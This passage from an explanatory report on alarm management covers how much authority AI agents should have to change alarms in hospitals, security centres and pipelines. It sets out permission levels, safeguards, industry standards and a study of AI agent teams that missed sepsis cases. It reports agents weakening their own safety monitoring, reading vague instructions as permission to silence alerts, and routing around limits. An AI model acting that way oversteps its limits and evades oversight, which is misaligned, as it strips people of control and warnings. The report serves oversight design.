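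Rollback also works only if the change being reversed caused the problem. Restoring an earlier version of the amiodarone reminder would not have fixed it, because the reminder's rule had stayed the same while the drug code changed.

### Reviewing a missed event

Once a missed event comes to light, a review should find out how the warning was lost and whether the same thing has happened to others:

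1. Save the raw data before the device overwrites it, along with the settings in force at the time and the history of changes.
2. Run the event through the current settings and each earlier version. This shows which change, if any, removed the alarm.
3. If the detector did raise an alarm, trace how far it got.
4. Search the suppressed alarms for similar events, back to the date of the change. This is possible only if the system keeps suppressed alarms for longer than events usually take to come to light, which for a data breach can be many months.
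5. Add the event to the recordings for future replay tests, and plant events like it.
6. Compare the loss with the limit that the team accepted before the change. If the team agreed to lose one true alarm in 20, a single miss may be within that limit, and tightening the settings after every miss would eventually bring all the false alarms back. If the search in step 4 finds a dozen more, the limit was probably wrong or the test behind it was too small.

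## What an AI agent may change, and who must approve it

A team that can test a change, watch its effects and undo it can consider letting an AI agent make some changes by itself. The agent can have one of four levels of authority:

1. *Report*: the agent reads alarms and settings and tells people what it finds, but can't change anything.
2. *Propose*: the agent drafts a specific change, with evidence, and a person decides whether to make it.
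3. *Act within fixed limits*: the agent makes changes by itself, but people have decided beforehand which settings it may change, how far and for how long.
4. *Act freely*: the agent has a goal, such as fewer false alarms, and chooses its own changes.

If a SOC tells an agent to reduce false alarms and lets it write any exclusion, the agent might exclude everything signed by a large software company, because that removes the most alerts. An agent that can only silence one rule for one program for a week will also make mistakes, but the other rules would still have a chance of catching an attack.

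An agent can act without approval when a mistake can't hide a real event. For example, it can try thousands of settings on a copy of last year's recordings, look up a patient's history, or add background to an alert, because none of these changes which alarms people see.

Protected alarms are at the other extreme, because a missed event would do severe, permanent harm and little else would catch it. For these, the agent should only report how many alarms were false and why, so that a person has to start any change deliberately. If the agent could present a finished proposal with an "approve" button, it would be very easy for someone to weaken a stopped-heart alarm at the end of a long shift. The drawback of this restriction is that staff may live with some false alarms for longer.

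For other alarms, an agent can earn more authority through its record at a lower level. Suppose people carefully check 300 of its proposals, each to silence one rule for one program, and find none that would have hidden a real attack. By the rule of three, the true share of harmful proposals is probably below 1%. That may be enough to let the agent make such changes without approval, but it isn't evidence about exclusions for whole folders. The record should restart when the company replaces the underlying model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

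### Permissions on a ward, in a SOC and on a pipeline

The table applies these levels to three workplaces. The numbers are only examples, and each organisation would have to test its own.

| Workplace | Change | Agent's level | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Ask a nurse to check a loose sensor | Act freely | Nobody |
| Ward | Make one patient's alarms more sensitive | Act within limits | Nobody beforehand, up to two extra alarms an hour |
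| Ward | Add up to five seconds' delay to a low-priority oxygen alarm | Act within limits | Nobody beforehand; the change ends with the shift |
| Ward | Fit limits to a patient's diagnosis | Propose | The patient's nurse or doctor |
| Ward | Weaken the stopped-heart alarm | Report | The hospital's alarm committee |
| SOC | Close an alert that repeats an open case | Act within limits | Nobody beforehand; people review a random sample |
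| SOC | Silence one rule for one program for a week | Propose | The analyst on shift |
| SOC | Exclude a folder or a signing certificate | Propose | The head of the SOC and a second analyst |
| Pipeline | Look up pressures, elevation and past alarms after a leak alarm | Act freely | Nobody |
| Pipeline | Group the alarms that follow from one stopped pump | Act within limits | Engineers approve the grouping rule in advance |
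| Pipeline | Loosen the leak threshold during start-up | Report | The control-room manager and a leak-detection engineer |
| Pipeline | Bypass an automatic shutdown | None | People only, under the bypass procedure |

On the ward, the five-second delay is meant for alarms like the yellow oxygen alarm in the Mayo Clinic's newborn unit, where a separate red alarm covered dangerous readings. Fitting limits to a diagnosis takes more judgement. For the San Francisco patient with atrial fibrillation, the best lower limit depended on the doctors' goal for the treatment. An agent that can read the notes may suggest a good limit, but the nurse or doctor knows whether the goal has changed since the notes were written.

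A security operations center (SOC) can give an agent more freedom to close alerts because the center usually has many past alerts to test the agent on. But the agent should close a repeated alert only if nothing has got worse. If the same alert appears on a second computer, an intruder may be spreading through the network.

Grouping pipeline alarms can hide signs of a rupture. When the pipeline at Marshall ruptured, the first signs included pressure alarms and the shutdown of a pump station. A rule that hid everything after a pump shutdown would have hidden some of that evidence. The controller should be able to open the full list of alarms, and a group should never include a leak alarm.

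### The failures that each safeguard prevents

An agent's permission to change alarms has to be explicit. If a manager tells an agent to "clean up the alert queue before Monday", the agent may conclude that silencing alerts is part of the job. People make similar mistakes. On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift lead followed a draft procedure that nobody had approved. The alarm system should therefore hold a list of what the agent may change and block everything else, however the agent interprets a general instruction.

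An AI agent should need less approval to make a detector more sensitive than to make it less sensitive, because staff notice extra false alarms within a day but may not notice for months that real warnings are missing.

An agent that can add alarms without limit can hide the real ones among false ones, and an attacker might trick it into doing so. In the example of 10,000 events a day, an agent allowed to add at most 20% more alarms could lower the threshold only from 2.5 to about 2.43. That would add 14 alarms a day and catch one more real event about every four days. A person would have to approve any lower threshold.

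ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, already sets such a limit for industrial control rooms. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), an average of six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable under the standard, and 12 is the most an operator can manage. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms, whereas the operators at Milford Haven had 275 in 11 minutes.

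Every suppression should expire so that it doesn't outlast the reason for it. Expiry does little good if the agent renews everything automatically, and an agent could renew 200 week-long suppressions every Monday in a few seconds. One remedy is to let the agent renew a suppression once, then require a person to approve a lasting change or let the alarm return. Expiry dates should also be spread out and fall when somebody is on duty to deal with the returning alarms.

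An agent needs a limit on its total change to a threshold as well as on each step. The monthly tuner described earlier raised the threshold by only 0.25 at a time, yet the detector ended up missing half of all real events. If the tuner had also been unable to go more than 0.5 above the last setting that people tested, it would have stopped at a threshold of 2.0, with a sensitivity of 84%. The total has to be measured from that tested setting, because steps of 0.25 would never reach the limit if each were measured from the previous month's setting.

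Losses from different kinds of change add up too. If a higher threshold, a longer delay and a new filter each lose 5% of the true alarms that remain, together they lose about 14%. The limit on total drift should therefore apply to the share of known real events that still raise an alarm under all the current settings combined. A replay test can measure this share.

Changing who receives an alarm or how it is delivered counts as changing its sensitivity. Otherwise, an agent that may not raise a threshold could still quiet the night-time alerts by sending the alarm to an email inbox instead of a pager. A slower queue can have the same effect, as it did for some of the urgent readings in Kim and colleagues' study. Before an agent changes an alarm's recipient, priority or volume, the team should ask whether the alarm will still reach someone who can act in time.

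Logs and saved settings should be stored where the agent can't edit them. For each change, the alarm system should record the old value, the new value, the time and the account that made it. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because an agent that is wrong about what it did will probably describe it wrongly. Without a reliable log, people may need old backup tapes to work out what changed, as they did for the missing lead-test reminders in Boston.

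Some control software already tracks suppressed alarms. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, a manual for one such product, describes an audit trail that records the user behind every suppression and a dashboard that updates the number of suppressed alarms every 30 seconds. But the agent needs its own account, because if it works through an operator's login, the log will attribute its changes to the operator.

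Siemens also recommends regularly comparing the live settings with the approved ones, and gives the example of an alarm limit that has moved from 10.0 to 99.99. This would catch changes missing from the log, as long as the agent can't edit the approved copy. The comparison takes little computing time, so a team could run it every hour.

No agent should adjust a monitor that watches it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In a SOC, security tools also raise alerts about the triage agent, and those alerts would normally join the queue that the agent handles. They should go straight to a person instead. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the random samples and planted events that people use to check its work, or ask another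 agent to change them.

### What existing rules say about changes by software

Industrial alarm standards have addressed some of these problems for years. An association of engineering companies published an influential guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and its current version is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard, IEC 62682, is adapted from ISA-18.2. Its second edition (IEC, 2022) covers every alarm that reaches an operator through a plant's control system.

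According to Siemens, ISA-18.2 describes three ways to suppress an alarm. An operator can *shelve* it, which hides it for a limited time before it automatically comes back. Engineers can have the system suppress it *by design* under certain conditions. Maintenance staff can take it *out of service*, for example during a repair, after recording the reason and any temporary alarm that replaces it.

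Shelving is the closest existing model for an agent's temporary suppressions, because it comes with a timer and a visible list. Both standards require control systems to offer it, but exida's *Alarm Shelving* notes that many companies hesitate to let operators use it. A plant that doesn't yet trust its trained operators to suppress alarms for a set time probably shouldn't start by letting an agent do it.

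Suppression by design already lets software suppress alarms without approval each time. VTScada's *Shelve Alarms*, another product manual, gives the example of suppressing alarms while the related equipment isn't running. An engineer writes the condition, and the software suppresses the alarm when that condition is met. IEC 62682 also has clauses on programmatic changes to alarm settings and on alarms that depend on a model of the process, so changes by software are clearly within its scope. InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) says that ISA-18.2, the American standard, covers the more advanced methods in less detail than basic alarms and doesn't require them everywhere.

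For lasting changes, such as a new alarm limit, both standards call for *management of change*, in which people review and authorise a change before it takes effect. IEC 62682 sets some requirements for this process but leaves each company to write its own procedure. A company could therefore test both ends of a range of settings and approve the range once for an agent, instead of approving every change within it. If the company's procedure doesn't mention software that chooses settings, the company should add a rule for such software before installing an agent.

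IEC 62682 leaves the design of *safety instrumented systems* to IEC 61511. These systems act without waiting for an operator, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. *Principles for alarm systems design* explains how suppressing an alarm differs from blocking a shutdown. If someone blocks the signal from an alarm to the shutdown system, the operator still sees the alarm, but the plant no longer shuts itself down. Overriding the shutdown action itself is "potentially dangerous" for the same reason.

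IEC 61511 requires every bypass to be authorised, indicated while active, and logged. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if other measures provide enough protection. The standard has no separate route for an AI agent that decides a bypass is needed, and there is no good reason to create one, because a shutdown system rarely needs to be disabled faster than a person can be asked.

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that use AI. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make after the device goes on sale, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, so it is a good example of permission to act within fixed limits. But it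 covers changes to the manufacturer's product, so a hospital that lets an agent adjust the ordinary alarm limits on its monitors would still need its own rules.

New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, applies to banks and some other financial firms that the state supervises. These firms must test their transaction monitoring before and after it goes live, document the thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and make sure any change is controlled, reported and audited. Every year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies. The rule doesn't distinguish between changes made by people and changes made by software, so it covers both, but it doesn't require a person to approve each change beforehand.

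The draft of Part 504 would also have barred firms from changing their monitoring because they lacked the staff to review the alerts, a practice similar to U.S. Bank's caps. The regulator dropped that ban from the final version. A complete ban might have been too strict, since a team can't review more alerts than it has time for, but a firm that raises a threshold because it lacks staff should at least have to say so.

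The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to keep automatic logs and to allow the people overseeing them to override or stop them. The Act also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A system that keeps learning can change after its approval without a new assessment if its maker set out the changes in advance. The US takes a similar approach to medical devices.

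An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many SOC agents probably won't be subject to these duties, because the Act doesn't treat components used only for cybersecurity as safety components.

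| Rule | Does it cover a change that software makes by itself? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Yes, where engineers set the conditions in advance | Review and authorise changes to alarm settings |
| IEC 61511 | It has no separate route for an AI agent | Authorise and log every bypass |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, if the authorised plan includes the change | Write and authorise the plan in advance |
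| Part 504 | Yes, in the same way as a change by a person | Control and audit changes; certify compliance every year |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, if the maker planned the change | Oversee the system and be able to stop it |

The standards and both approval systems let software act alone only after people have decided what it may do. Part 504 is less strict about prior approval, but a senior officer who has to certify the results has a strong reason to ask what the agent changed.

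### Fast attacks and tired approvers

The case for letting agents act without approval is that nobody can review a request for each of 10,000 alerts a day, and an attack can progress overnight before a manager approves a response. At Ireland's health service, an agent with permission to disconnect servers could have acted on the warning that the antivirus provider sent the day before the attack.

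But disconnecting a server is a way of responding to an alarm rather than silencing it. The need for speed is a good reason to let an agent raise an extra alarm, call an engineer or isolate a computer, although isolation can also do harm, as the customer with the silent call centre found. It is a much weaker reason to let an agent suppress alarms, because another hour of an unwanted alarm usually does little harm.

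A flood of alarms is the main exception. The operators at Milford Haven needed help within seconds, and a request to approve each suppression would have added to the flood. Engineers can decide in advance which alarms to group during an upset, so that the agent can act at once on groupings people have already approved.

Approval also has a weakness, because each request is much like another alarm. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and two of the proposed changes would hide real events. Reviewing all 200 at two minutes each would take one person six hours and 40 minutes. An approver who clicked "yes" every time would be right 99% of the time but would let both harmful changes through.

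Now suppose the agent may make 180 of the safest changes by itself. The approver has 20 requests left and can spend 20 minutes on each in the same working day. If both harmful requests are among them, one request in ten is harmful, which gives the approver a better reason to stay alert. This works only if people have sorted the changes correctly, so they should also check a sample of the 180.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge an AI agent's requests to change alarms. Experiments with alarms offer some indirect evidence, but their results are mixed. An approver who matched the odds, as most students did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, would reject about one request in 100, and not necessarily the one that should be rejected. Layman and Roden's volunteers showed no clear sign of missing more attacks when false alarms were common, but their session was too short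 to be a good guide to how someone would perform in the sixth hour of approving requests.

An organisation can test its approvers by planting harmful requests among the real ones and blocking any that get approved. If approvers reject all 20 planted requests, the 95% upper bound on the share they would let through is still 14%, which is far from proof of careful review. But if they approve eight of the 20, the organisation knows that approval provides little protection.

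The approval request should show how many alarms would disappear, a few examples of them, the result of the replay test and when the change will expire. If nobody answers, the old setting should stay. If the agent could go ahead after an hour of silence, it wouldn't really need approval, and its changes would be most likely to go through when the team is busiest.

### When AI agents approve each other's work

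A second AI agent may seem a natural replacement for a human approver because it doesn't get tired. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several arrangements in which AI agents reviewed each other's work. One task, writing software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, was similar to setting an alarm threshold.

The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The test used records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covered only 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases. The agents therefore had to either miss patients or overspend, and the researchers measured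 which they chose.

They compared an agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers typically repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model. With three of the five models, the team's software caught far fewer cases:

| Model | Change in sensitivity, team compared with one agent |
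|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, but greater ability didn't always make teams worse. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, it had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four. A hospital or SOC therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, will behave well in a team on another task.

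The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before a coder could finish it. They tested separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to check the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap. A SOC that has one agent propose exclusions and another approve them could therefore have an approval for every exclusion but little extra protection.

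Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the problem is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and, when they did discover this, to try to fix it. Across all five models, a lone agent's software was on average 24 points more sensitive than a team's. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

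This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts, and it had access to the number of patients the finished software had missed, which could have biased its judgements. It had to quote evidence for each one, which should limit that bias. The link was also weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

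Giving one agent responsibility for the whole system helped most. The manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, with authority to change any file, including other coders' work. On average, this raised sensitivity by 26 points compared with an ordinary team, although the results were uneven for two of the models. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable approach. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work, nor did telling coders to pass their concerns to the manager.

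A higher score in this experiment isn't always better. Software that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at $4,000 per patient and with 72 people treated unnecessarily. The written statement seems to have worked largely by making the agents more cautious, which in an alarm system would mean more false alarms. A safety lead for alarms should therefore be responsible for false alarms as well as missed events.

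The experiment involved only AI agents, all from one company, so it can't show how human approvers would behave. But some of the human failures look similar. At Target, one team forwarded the alarm and the other did nothing, and on the Deepwater Horizon, Mike Williams could report the inhibited alarm but not restore it. A hospital, security operations center or pipeline company that uses agents should name one person who is responsible for the whole alarm system, regardless of who made the latest change, and who can restore any setting without asking permission.
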